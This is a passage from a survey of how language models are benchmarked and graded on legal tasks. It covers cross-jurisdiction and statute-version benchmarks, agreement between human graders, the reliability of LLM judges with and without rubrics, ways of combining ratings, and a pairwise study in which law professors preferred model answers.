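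*CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, uses the same facts for questions about Chinese, Californian and German law, so only the law varies. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's approval, in California the buyer may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need the consent or later approval of the buyer's legal representative.

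The benchmark has 6,149 questions of three kinds. In the first, the model must give the result under one named legal system. In the second, it must choose the right set of three results from several options. In the third, it must match each legal system to its result from a pool of candidates. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly. In the last column, an answer counts as correct only if all three matches are right.

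| Model | One legal system | Choosing the set | Matching each result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8% | 99.1% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.8% | 86.6% | 30.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models may know the rules of each legal system but confuse them with one another. This is plausible for Llama, which correctly matched 42% of the Chinese results, 66% of the German ones and 78% of the Californian ones. Its mistakes often affected only one system, as we would expect if it confused their rules.

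GPT-5.6's scores are harder to explain this way. It matched between 47% and 51% of the results for each system and got all three right on 43.7% of questions, so it usually got everything right or almost everything wrong. Yang and colleagues kept only questions on which GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had agreed on the answer, and legal reviewers then checked them. So it would be surprising if GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed more than half of the matching questions because they knew less law than their predecessors. A problem with the prompt or the answer format may account for part of the drop.

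The same selection removed questions that strong models found difficult, which helps explain the near-perfect scores in the first two columns. Citations were weaker, even on the questions about one legal system. The seven models' citation F1 scores, which measure overlap with the authorities the researchers expected, ranged from 46% to 68%.

### Inaccurate, irrelevant or both?

An answer that relies on the wrong country's law to settle a dispute always fails on relevance. It usually fails on accuracy too, depending on what it claims about the rule.

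Suppose an answer about Ana and Ben says that under German law Ana could not withdraw her offer before 10 March. This is true but irrelevant to a question about traditional common law. Answer B applies the same rule without naming a country, so readers will take it as a statement of the common law, which is false. In most of the Australian examples, the models made the same mistake as Answer B by presenting foreign doctrine as if it applied in Australia.

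A grader who scores accuracy and relevance separately should record such a mistake under both, so that a developer trying to fix it can tell whether the model has learned a false rule or applied a true one in the wrong country. In a total mark, the grader should deduct for it only once, just as German examiners may not count one error twice.

If the question doesn't name the governing law, it would be unfair to penalize a model for failing to guess it. But the response should identify the law it assumes or include a question about which law applies.

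### The law on the right date

A rule can also come from the right country but the wrong year. An amendment to China's Arbitration Law, for example, took effect on 27 August 2009, so a dispute governed by the law as it stood in March 1998 requires the original version.

*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions of time in Chinese law. Gemini 3 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, had the highest overall score, 84.6 out of 100. The models were good at working out the order of events in a case, where the best scores exceeded 98%. They did much worse at naming the version of a statute in force on a given date, where the highest score was Gemini's 60.6%.

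| Task | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 with reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say when a version took effect | 78.6% | 80.6% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| Say whether a version was in force on a date | 66.9% | 90.8% | 64.2% | 92.9% |
| Name the version in force on a date | 60.0% | 58.6% | 59.5% | 60.6% |

Reasoning greatly improved the yes-or-no answers, which random guessing would get right about half the time, but it made almost no difference to naming the version of a statute. In about 85% of the version-naming errors, averaged across models and settings, the model named the right statute and got only the version label wrong. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 most often left the label out. With reasoning, it did so less often but more often added a label to a statute that should have had none.

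Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. A model that writes "revision" where the official title has "amendment" gets no credit, even if it would apply the right text. The task also tests memory, whereas a lawyer would look up the version. But leaving out the version label can be a real mistake, because in this benchmark a title without one means the original statute. Someone who relied on the answer could read a provision that the legislature had since changed.

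### Help for people without a lawyer

Answer A would satisfy an examiner, but if Ana still refused to paint, Ben might also want to know how to write to her, what he could claim, which court handles small disputes, and who could help him for free. Lou and Shin (2026) observe in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that benchmark researchers often assume language models can improve access to justice for people without lawyers. A test of legal reasoning alone cannot confirm that assumption.

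Stanford Justice Innovation's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks* proposes 22 criteria for judging answers to people with civil legal problems. Its reviewers included legal-aid lawyers, staff from court self-help centres and people who run legal help websites, all of whom see what users do with the advice.

In November 2026, Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures published a test of 23 models as a first point of contact for such people. Vals AI's *Qwen 3.8 Max* calls the test the Access to Justice Benchmark and lists Qwen 3.8 Max first, with 76.37%. NextLadder had taken part in Vals AI's August funding round, according to Sacra's *Vals AI*.

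EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) describes a benchmark of 504 scenarios involving the law of six American states. Legal-aid experts helped develop the scenarios, and the published results use half of them. GPT-5 played the person seeking help. The model under test could search the web and ask follow-up questions, and an automatic grader then scored the conversation against an expert's rubric.

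The models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining the law, but only 30% to 50% when they had to name a specific service, such as a local legal-aid group. No model met 80% of all criteria, the threshold Vals AI had set for a dependable first contact.

The models could search the web, so lack of access to current information can't fully explain the weak referrals. Many of them gave only a general answer. For 21 of the 23 models, at least 70% of final responses included a national legal directory. A directory is on topic, and every entry in it may be correct, but the user still has to work out which organisation covers their area.

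The results come from simulated conversations, and GPT-5 may describe legal problems more clearly than a frightened tenant would. A model that names the right local office has given a relevant answer, but the office may not have anyone free to take the case. EconoTimes cites a 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, in which legal-aid organisations turned away 49% of requests.

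## Who grades the answers, and how ratings become one score

Lawyers often give the same legal answer quite different marks. Researchers who use a language model as a grader usually test it by comparing its marks with the lawyers', so disagreement among the lawyers limits what the comparison can show. Researchers then combine ratings for accuracy, coherence or other qualities into one score, and the method they use can change which answer scores highest.

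### How far lawyers disagree

In 1968 Stephen Klein and Frederick Hart reported on 17 American law professors who had graded the same essays without a scoring guide. Nagl gives the reliability of a single professor's grade as an intraclass correlation (ICC) of .58. The ICC is the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the answers. At .58, more than two fifths of the variation came from differences between graders and from chance.

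Averaging several grades gives a more reliable score, because harsh and generous grades partly cancel out. If one grader has a reliability of r, the average of k graders' grades has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = .58, the formula gives .81 for three professors and .96 for all 17, which matches the figure in the study.

Clemens Hufeld (2024) measured the disagreement in grade points. In his study, 23 graders marked 15 scripts from a German mock exam for beginners, with 15 or 16 graders per script. They had a model solution but no list of points to award. On the German scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average. The pass mark is 4, so a gap of that size can separate a fail from a comfortable pass. Two graders picked at random would usually be closer than this, since the range grows with the number of graders. *BenGER* (Nagl,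 Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 42% of the grades in Hufeld's study lay within one point of the script's mean.

BenGER is a benchmark of German case solutions. Three reviewers graded each of 45 answers blind, and the gap between the highest and lowest marks for an answer averaged 23.9 points out of 100. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was .63 for one reviewer and .84 for the average of three. Although the reviewers shared a list of criteria, they were only slightly more consistent than the professors of 1968.

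A list of points written for the exam seems to help more. In a German public-law mock exam that Nagl describes, the spread between graders was 5.25 grade points without such a list and 2.94 with one, though two different groups did the grading. Nagl also cites research showing that grades rise with an answer's length, legible handwriting and legal jargon, and that graders give marks closer to a grade they have already seen. Human grades are therefore a better check on a model judge when the graders work independently.

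### Kappa and correlation

For yes-or-no decisions such as pass or fail, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two lawyers each pass 80 of 100 answers and agree on 84 of them. If they had passed answers at random at the same rate, they would have agreed on about 68, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. For grades with more than two levels, a weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement.

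Many studies of model judges report a correlation, r, which shows whether two sets of marks rise and fall together. A judge that gives every answer three points more than the lawyers do would still have a perfect correlation with them. The inflated marks do no harm when ranking models, but they could let many answers pass that should fail.

### Judges with general criteria alone

The simplest model judge receives an answer and some general criteria, such as correctness or clarity. Nagl cites two legal tests in which this method failed almost completely. In the first, open-weight models graded students' take-home solutions in German criminal law without a sample solution or a rubric. The correlation between their grades and those of research assistants was near zero or even negative.

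In the second test, from LeMAJ, Enguehard and colleagues used ready-made judges from the DeepEval software package to grade answers to questions about contracts. The judges received the contract but no reference answer. Their correctness scores correlated with those of legal experts at .08 for the company's own contracts and .02 for contracts from LegalBench. For relevance, the correlations were .00 and .08. The relevance judge gave almost every answer a nearly perfect score. It matched the experts on 45% of the LegalBench answers, but mainly because the experts considered about half of them fully relevant.

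These figures may somewhat understate how good the judges are. More than 90% of the answers were fully correct, so the judges had little variation to detect. Enguehard and colleagues point out that a single changed prediction can then shift the correlation a lot.

LeMAJ's own method checks an answer one assertion at a time. Its correctness score is the number of correct assertions divided by the total number of correct and incorrect ones. The method did better with the same underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows correlations with the experts' scores.

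| Judge | Correctness, company's contracts | Correctness, LegalBench | Relevance, company's contracts | Relevance, LegalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEval, general criteria | .08 | .02 | .00 | .08 |
| LeMAJ, single assertions | .26 | .70 | .37 | .35 |

The .70 probably overstates the tool's performance, because Enguehard and colleagues added 20 deliberately wrong or partly wrong answers to the 150 from LegalBench, and planted mistakes may be easier to find than natural ones. The .26 on the company's own contracts is a weak result for a tool meant to decide which answers lawyers can skip.

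Working through single assertions also raised agreement between two lawyers on correctness from 77% to 88%. Agreement on relevance barely changed, from 53% to 54%, which Enguehard and colleagues attribute to relevance being subjective and lawyers having no common standard for it. The correctness figures are less impressive than they look, because they aren't corrected for chance. Two lawyers who each gave full marks to a random 90% of the answers would agree at least 81% of the time.

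Stronger models can grade with less guidance. Nagl reports a study of 205 student scripts from four American law school finals, in which GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at .66 to .80 with an open prompt. With the professor's rubric, the correlations were .78 to .93. Scoring each rubric element separately did not improve on that, nor did pairwise comparison. Grades based on general instructions can therefore range from useless to fairly good, depending on the model and the answers.

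### General criteria with a reference solution

BenGER's judge also uses general criteria. The ten criteria include the correctness of the result, the issues identified, the application of rules to facts, and terminology. But the judge also receives an expert's solution to the problem. The ten scores add up to a mark out of 100, which a fixed table converts to the German scale.

Nagl and colleagues tested the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, on the 45 answers that the blind reviewers had graded. The answers covered 15 tasks, each completed once by a person alone, once by a person with AI help and once by a model. The judge's marks correlated with the reviewers' average at r = .76, and agreement on pass or fail was κ = .60. The judge's average mark was almost identical to the reviewers', but its marks for individual answers typically differed from theirs by 10.8 points out of 100.

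The judge's .76 is its correlation with the average of three reviewers, so the fair comparison is how well another lawyer would match that average. The single-reviewer ICC of .63 measures how well individual reviewers agree with each other instead. A fourth reviewer as reliable as the others would correlate with the average at roughly √(.63 × .84), or .73, so the judge agreed with the reviewers about as well as another lawyer would have.

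The judge did worse on answers that models had written, and r fell to .64. Nagl and colleagues also used a stricter test, which counts how many of the human reviewers the judge could replace without a loss of agreement. GPT-5.4-mini could replace three of the five reviewers on answers written by people, with or without AI help, but none on the model-written answers. The five other judges they tried also did worse on model-written answers. With only 15 model-written answers and five reviewers, both results for GPT-5.4-mini are very uncertain. The confidence interval for three out of five runs from 15% to 95%.

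BenGER's judge and the reviewers disagreed most about presentation and about results reached by different reasoning from the reference solution's. The judge, like LEXam's, may therefore give too low a score to a sound argument that departs from the reference solution.

The five other judges re-graded the answers. Some judges were stricter than others, but all five ranked the 12 tested systems much as GPT-5.4-mini did, with correlations of .92 to .97.

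### Rubrics written for each task

A rubric for Ana and Ben's dispute might award 8 points for saying that a revocation takes effect only on arrival and 6 for saying that Ben accepted when he posted his letter, and deduct 10 for any claim that a revocation takes effect on posting. Answer C would earn neither award and lose 10 points, even if the judge model could not state the law on revocation itself.

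For *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), legal experts wrote rubrics containing about 12,500 items in all for 850 questions drawn from Chinese legal practice. Each question took an average of three hours. In one example, a couple had divorced on paper, kept living together and later disagreed over lottery winnings and a flat. A model's answer got 76.5 points out of 80 from a judge without the rubric, but 49 when the rubric was used. The conclusion earned full marks, but the answer left out why the couple had divorced, skipped a step in the analysis and omitted statutes that the experts expected. This one example was chosen to make a point, so it doesn't show how large the difference usually is.

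To choose a judge, Shi and colleagues had three experts and three models grade a sample of answers using the same rubrics, then compared the models' scores with the experts'.

| Judge | Case analysis | Document drafting | Client consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview | .81 | .72 | .86 |
| GPT-5.1 | .81 | .71 | .47 |
| Qwen3-Max | .61 | .75 | .85 |

Even with a rubric, some models are evidently better judges than others. GPT-5.1 was as good as Gemini at grading case analysis but far worse at grading consultations, where the rubrics list facts that the tested model should have asked the client about. Shi and colleagues picked Gemini as the judge, so it also graded its own answers in the benchmark.

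*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses narrower criteria. It has 649 questions on Chinese law and 12,337 criteria, each covering one requirement. Experts gave each criterion a value between −10 and 10 points. The judge decides only whether an answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points. The annotation cost about $154,000, which helps explain why many researchers prefer general criteria.

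The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with individual experts on 79.4% of the criteria, for a kappa of .59. Chance agreement works out to about 50%, so the judge achieved about three fifths of the possible improvement over chance. Errors on single criteria partly cancel out over a whole benchmark. When the judge and the experts ranked six models, they agreed on the order of 90% of the pairs.

Other model judges agreed with Qwen3.6-27B on about 99% of the pairs. Many of these pairs were easy to order, because four of the 18 models compared scored below 18% and the rest scored above 56%. Model judges could also agree because they make the same mistakes, and their agreement does not replace a comparison with lawyers.

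Chen and colleagues sorted their criteria into six dimensions. All 18 models scored higher on clarity and structure than on legal accuracy. Kimi K2.6, which came first overall, scored 92.7% on clarity and 68.5% on accuracy, while GPT-5.2 scored 86.0% on clarity and 37.8% on accuracy. A judge that lets good organisation raise its accuracy scores will overrate answers like these.

The most direct evidence that guidance matters comes from a study of German exams that Nagl reviews. GPT-5 agreed better with the human graders when it had a sample solution, better still when it had the grading scheme, and best when it had both. Nagl lists weighted kappas that rose from .31 with neither aid to .60 with both for criminal law, and from .58 to .91 for public law. But the public-law set had only 16 scripts, and the same aids made GPT-5.1 agree less with the graders. Guidance therefore probably helps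 most model judges, but researchers still have to check the one they use.

### Asking for "accuracy, coherence and relevance"

When a model rates answers using only the general criteria of accuracy, coherence and relevance, its ratings are weak evidence of legal quality unless researchers have also compared them with lawyers' ratings of similar answers. The American exam results show that the two sets of ratings may agree, but the German and LeMAJ results show that researchers shouldn't assume they will.

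The lack of guidance harms accuracy scoring most, because the judge has to rely on its own knowledge of the law. Nagl cites research finding that judges without a reference answer agree with experts only on questions the judges can answer themselves. A judge that wrongly believed a revocation takes effect when it is posted would probably give Answer C full marks on all three dimensions and mark down Answer A.

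A judge can assess coherence with less outside help, since the answer contains both the reasons and the conclusion. It still needs the researchers' definition of coherence, because the word has several meanings. To assess relevance, it needs a list of the issues that the facts raise. In the LeMAJ study, lawyers agreed with each other on relevance only about half the time, so a low correlation between their relevance ratings and the judge's may reflect unreliable human ratings as well as a poor judge. Researchers should therefore report how well their human graders agreed with each other, which few of the studies in Nagl's survey do.

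### The Polish appeals exam

An LLM judge can make serious grading errors even with detailed guidance. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the exam that selects members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Human candidates must be qualified lawyers with at least five years' experience in the field. They answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then have two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts. Each part is worth up to 100 points.

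GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish open-weight model Bielik did reasonably well on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part. The official committee gave their three judgments between 8 and 37 points and failed all three for cardinal errors, which are serious enough to fail a judgment on their own. According to Nagl, a model judge that had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave the same judgments 85 to 90 points.

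The judgments probably looked convincing. Karp and colleagues had tuned their system on five earlier exams, and they had written in advance the sentences on formal requirements, such as deadlines and fees. For that part, the model only had to extract the right details from the facts. The weaknesses they report include invented content, incorrect citations of legal provisions and poor argument.

The gap may have arisen because the judge gave credit for everything the judgments got right, while the committee treated one error as decisive. If so, a list of fatal errors might have brought the scores closer together, but Nagl notes that nobody has tested this. Three judgments from one exam are too few to show how often such a gap occurs, but they show that a judge given the correct solution can still pass work that experts consider hopeless.

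The wording of an answer can also sway a model judge, whatever the quality of the law in it.

### Averages and weights

Suppose a grader rates the four sample answers about Ana and Ben on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is best.

| Answer | Accuracy | Coherence | Relevance | Plain average | Accuracy counts half | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.75 | 3 |
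| C | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.67 | 3.0 | 1 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1 |

Answer B loses two points for accuracy because it states a false rule. Answer C is consistent but reaches the wrong result. A stricter grader might take a point off C's relevance for ignoring Ben's question about instalments, which would lower its average to 3.33. Answer D is accurate but mostly irrelevant.

On a plain average, C scores higher than D, 3.67 to 3.0, although C's conclusion that Ben has no contract is wrong. Averaging lets strength in one dimension make up for weakness in another, so C's two full marks offset its one failure. But C's coherence doesn't help Ben, and a well-argued wrong answer may even do more harm than a muddled one, because he is more likely to believe it.

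Giving accuracy more weight can reverse the order. If accuracy counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, D beats C by 3.5 to 3.0. If accuracy has weight w and the other two share the rest equally, C scores 5 − 4w and D scores 2 + 3w, so D scores higher when w is above 3/7, or about 43%. That threshold applies only to these ratings, and with a different pair of answers, a weight of 43% could still give the wrong answer the higher score.

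Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) used weighted scores to compare four AI products with a group of lawyers on 200 American legal research questions. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing their source.

| Criterion | Full marks require | Scale | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A correct answer with at most minor omissions | 0–3 | 50% |
| Authoritativeness | The expected citations, all relevant and still valid | 0–3 | 40% |
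| Appropriateness | A clear text, ready to send to a colleague or client | 0–2 | 10% |

The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. None of the three criteria corresponds to relevance. Omissions lower the accuracy score, and wordiness lowers the appropriateness score, on which an answer can lose at most a tenth of its marks. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers lost points because their shorter answers left out elements of the reference answers, so the ranking partly reflects how much the graders valued completeness.

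The weights also allow some odd results. If each rating counts as a share of its maximum, a clearly written but wrong answer that cites all the expected sources gets 50%, while a correct and clear answer with no citations gets 60%. That ten-point difference seems small, though a lawyer could at least use the citations in the wrong answer to find the mistake.

At least two people graded each answer, and Vals AI averaged their scores. A third person checked every score of zero, which protected the products and the lawyers from unfair zeros but did not correct unfairly high scores.

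### Letting the worst defect decide

Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, reject averaging for contract clauses. A clause that limits a company's liability may be clear, grammatical and well organised, and still be unenforceable because it lacks an exception for fraud. They rate each clause on nine dimensions from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (likely to be void, illegal or the cause of a lawsuit), so that high numbers are bad. The final score is the worst of the nine:

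final risk = max(s₁, s₂, …, s₉)

A clause with eight ratings of 1 and one of 5 gets a 5. Its average would be 1.4, which sounds nearly perfect.

The study applied this rule to 8,869 clauses generated by four small, cheap models. The clauses covered 22 topics and three kinds of deal: between businesses, with consumers and with governments.

| Final risk | Share of clauses |
|---|---|
| 1, ready to use | 23.9% |
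| 2, generally safe | 16.8% |
| 3, ambiguous or risky | 36.3% |
| 4, problematic or possibly unenforceable | 22.9% |
| 5, highly dangerous | under 0.1% (7 clauses) |

GPT-5.4 Nano did best, with 42.6% of its clauses ready to use and 12.8% rated 4 or 5. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the figures were 9.3% and 27.9%. Narayanan and Singh describe Gemini's clauses as fluent but legally soft, a weakness that an average could hide.

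The study concludes that its results support the worst-defect rule, but the evidence is thin. Its section on the rule gives no scores for the same clauses under averaging, so it cannot show how many verdicts the rule changed or whether lawyers would have agreed with the changes. Three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did the grading, and people reviewed about 10% of the clauses. The study leaves measuring agreement between graders to future work.

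Agreement between graders matters more under this rule than under averaging, because a single mistaken rating can decide the result. If a grader has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a serious defect on each dimension, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm across nine dimensions is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. One of the nine dimensions is whether the model's output remains stable when the prompt changes, which nobody can tell from a single clause. This dimension was among those on which the models scored worst, so guesswork may have determined some of the final scores.

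Another drawback of the rule is that sample answers C and D tie at 1, because D's irrelevance counts as heavily as C's wrong conclusion. A lawyer might reasonably refuse to send Ben either answer, but the tied scores don't show that only C would mislead him about whether he has a contract.

### Setting a minimum for accuracy

A compromise is to fail any answer below a minimum accuracy score, so that coherence can't make up for a wrong conclusion, and average the scores of each remaining answer. With a minimum of 3, C fails, while A keeps its 5.0, B its 4.0 and D its 3.0. With a minimum of 4, B fails too, and D moves up to second place. Which minimum is better depends on whether the score is for judging this one answer or for predicting how the model will handle other problems.

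The minimum doesn't cover relevance, so D passes even though it never mentions the revocation. Adding a minimum of 2 for relevance would make D fail. But lawyers agree less about relevance than about correctness, at least in the LeMAJ study, so a relevance minimum would be harder to apply fairly.

German examiners face the same choice with cardinal errors. Nagl reports that they disagree about which errors should be enough to fail a script, and that the literature advises them to define these errors beforehand and penalize them with either a deduction or a cap on the grade. Test authors could also define fatal errors in advance, for example by stating that an answer fails if it denies the contract between Ana and Ben. If lawyers could defend either result, the fatal error would have to be something else, such as relying on a rule that the courts have rejected.

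Like the worst-defect rule, a minimum makes small differences between graders more important. If one grader gives B a 3 for accuracy and another gives it a 2, its plain average is 4.0 with the first grader and 3.67 with the second, but with a minimum of 3 it drops from second place to a fail. BenGER's judge was off by 10.8 points out of 100 on a typical answer, or about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, which is enough to move many borderline answers across the minimum. When two graders put an answer on different sides of the minimum, a third could settle it, much as Vals AI did with its zeros.

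## Contracts professors compare model and human answers

In pairwise comparison, each expert chooses between two answers, weighing their qualities as they see fit, so researchers need no formula for combining ratings. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* with 16 American contracts professors, who preferred language models' answers to their colleagues' about three times out of four.

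### The experiment

The researchers invited all 60 professors who had taught from the casebook *Studies in Contract Law* in the previous four years. Sixteen professors from 14 law schools accepted. Each submitted eight questions of the kind students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40, ten from each of four categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Recall of a case or code | Why did a court treat a shop's second advertisement as an offer, but not its first? |
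| Recall of doctrine | When is an offer irrevocable? |
| Hypothetical | Someone offers $10,000 to the winner of a swim to Alcatraz and revokes when the swimmers are halfway. Can the winner claim the prize? |
| Policy | Why can't the person making an offer stipulate that silence counts as acceptance? |

Many of the questions are about contract formation. The question about irrevocable offers covers the point Answer B gets wrong in Ana and Ben's case.

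Each professor then answered ten questions written by others. The instructions allowed about three minutes per answer and discouraged research. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions. NotebookLM runs largely on the same model but could also search the casebook. Their prompts set a length of 50 to 108 words, or up to 155 if the question needed it.

In August 2025 the professors judged pairs of answers without knowing who had written them. They had to choose the answer they would rather give a student, with no ties allowed, and could flag either answer as harmful to learning. They made 2,918 comparisons, some of which were between the two models' answers.

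Gemini won 75.9% of its comparisons with professors' answers and NotebookLM won 74.8%. The rates varied little by question type. Gemini's ranged from 74.2% on hypotheticals to 77.2% on recall of cases and codes, and NotebookLM's from 72.7% to 76.8% on the same types. Individual professors' answers won between 3% and 51% of their comparisons with the models. All 16 judges preferred the models' answers overall, and the most sceptical judge chose them 56% of the time.

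The average harmful-answer rate was 3.53% for the models and 12.06% for the professors. For each answer, Salinas and colleagues took the share of its judges who had flagged it at least once, then averaged these shares across answers. Judges saw each model answer more often than each professor's answer, and the extra chances to flag it, if anything, raised the models' rate. The professors' rates ranged from 1% to almost 40%. Leaving out the professor with the highest rate would lower their average only to about 10%, so one poor set of answers doesn't explain the gap.

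### The Bradley-Terry model

A win rate depends on the opposition, as in sport. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this by giving each competitor a strength, ξ, and choosing the strengths that best fit all the results together. The probability that A beats B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

Suppose judges compare sample answers A and B 100 times and prefer A 75 times. The model puts A's strength 1.10 above B's, because 1 / (1 + e^(−1.10)) = 0.75. Only differences in strength matter, so B's strength can be set to zero. If judges also prefer B to D two times out of three, B is 0.69 stronger than D. The model then predicts that judges would prefer A to D about 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

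In the professors' study, the Bradley-Terry ranking puts Gemini first, the best professor second and NotebookLM third. Gemini's lead over NotebookLM is statistically significant, although their win rates against professors differ by only about one percentage point. Those rates leave out the comparisons between the two models, of which Gemini won about 60%. The formula would predict only about 52% from their results against professors alone. A single scale of strength therefore doesn't fit both sets of results exactly, and the ranking is a compromise between them.

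Access to the casebook did not give NotebookLM an advantage. It won 42% of its comparisons with Gemini on questions the casebook could answer and 40% across all questions. Salinas and colleagues suggest that Gemini may already have encoded first-year contract law well enough, or that long chapters distracted NotebookLM from the relevant passages.

### Length and style

Judges might have preferred the models' answers for their style. To test this, Salinas and colleagues measured seven features of each answer: length, organisation, legal references, nuance, confident tone, readability, and teaching devices such as questions to the student. A program can measure all of these without assessing whether the law is right. The researchers then used logistic regression to predict which of two answers the judges would prefer from the differences in these features.

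Length was the only feature that significantly raised an answer's chances of winning. An increase of one standard deviation in log length multiplied the odds by about 1.9. More readable answers and those with more teaching devices did worse. The readability result is surprising because judges were asked to consider clarity, but the readability formula penalises long words and sentences, which legal precision sometimes requires.

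The models won more often than the seven features predicted, especially where those features favoured the professor. Salinas and colleagues conclude that content probably accounts for part of the preference. This is plausible, but the unexplained part also includes the effect of any aspect of style that the features miss, such as polish. On the other hand, adjusting for length may remove some real differences in content, because mentioning an exception to a rule takes more words.

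The length limits in the prompts don't resolve the question either, because the researchers took them from the sample answers that professors had submitted with their questions, not from the three-minute answers that were compared with the models' answers. Julian Nyarko, who led the study, says in the Stanford Law School interview *When AI Outperforms Law Professors* that the models' answers were often more complete and covered exceptions, while the professors usually went straight to the point.

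### Whether the judges shared a standard

Salinas and colleagues also tested whether the professors applied a common standard or followed their personal tastes. For pairs of one Gemini answer and one professor's answer, they calculated how often two judges of the same pair agreed. They compared this with the lowest agreement arithmetically possible given Gemini's win rate. If a share p of judges prefers Gemini, that minimum is |1 − 2p|, or 52% when p is 0.76. The judges agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on recall of cases and codes, and 65% in the other two categories. The researchers interpret agreement above the minimum as evidence of a shared professional standard.

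The minimum is too low a baseline for agreement, because judges who independently chose Gemini 76% of the time, whatever the merits of the particular answers, would agree on about 64% of pairs (0.76² + 0.24²). Agreement is clearly higher than 64% only on the policy questions.

The differences between professors are better evidence that the judges shared a standard. Professors' win rates against the models ranged from 3% to 51%, but would have been similar if the judges had simply liked the models' answers in general. Judges also tended to choose a professor's answer over a model's more often when that professor had done well with the other judges.

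### Ranking newer models

To include more models without asking the professors for more time, Salinas and colleagues used Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, as a judge. They first tested it on 754 pairs that the professors had judged. For each professor, they removed that professor's vote, found the majority choice among the others, and checked whether the professor and Llama each agreed with it. Llama matched the majority about as often as the most typical professor did.

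It then judged 42,652 pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, followed by ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every AI system ranked above the professors' average. Nyarko says in the interview that the gap grows as models improve. The overall trend fits this, but Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Salinas and colleagues suspect that Google stopped tuning its models for teaching.

The check provides stronger support for the finding that models beat the professors than for the ranking of the models. A judge that always chose the model's answer would match the majority on most pairs that included a professor's answer. The published agreement rates combine those pairs with pairs of two models, so they don't show how well Llama can tell two good models apart. Salinas and colleagues also express more confidence in the general pattern than in the order of closely ranked systems.

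### JudgmentBench

Salinas and colleagues chose pairwise comparison partly because earlier research had found it better than rubrics for qualities that are hard to define. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on legal work in *JudgmentBench*. They took 30 tasks from a benchmark by the legal AI company Harvey, such as drafting a client email about a merger or arguments against a court brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers intended to be excellent, good or intermediate, following instructions that asked for different degrees of analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance.

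Fifty-one lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience assessed the answers. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with an expert's rubric or compared them in pairs. The researchers then measured how well each method recovered the intended order.

| Measure | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, combining all lawyers | .908 | .150 |
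| Individual comparisons in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per assessment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The .908 is possible even if individual lawyers often chose the worse answer, because it combines about 17 choices per task for each pair of quality levels. If 17 lawyers each independently have a 67% chance of choosing the better answer, the majority will choose it more than nine times out of ten. Combining more rubric scores wouldn't help in the same way if the rubric gives points for the wrong things. About three quarters of the comparisons on single rubric criteria were ties, so a single criterion usually did not separate the levels.

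The excellent answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so length may have influenced the lawyers' choices. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the weaker answer in 300 pairs with a new version longer than the excellent one, and had 12 of the lawyers reconsider those pairs. The share of choices favouring the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

They estimate the effect of length by assuming that it helped the excellent answer before the change as much as it hurt it afterwards. If L is the effect of length and Q the effect of everything else, in percentage points:

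- before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
- after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

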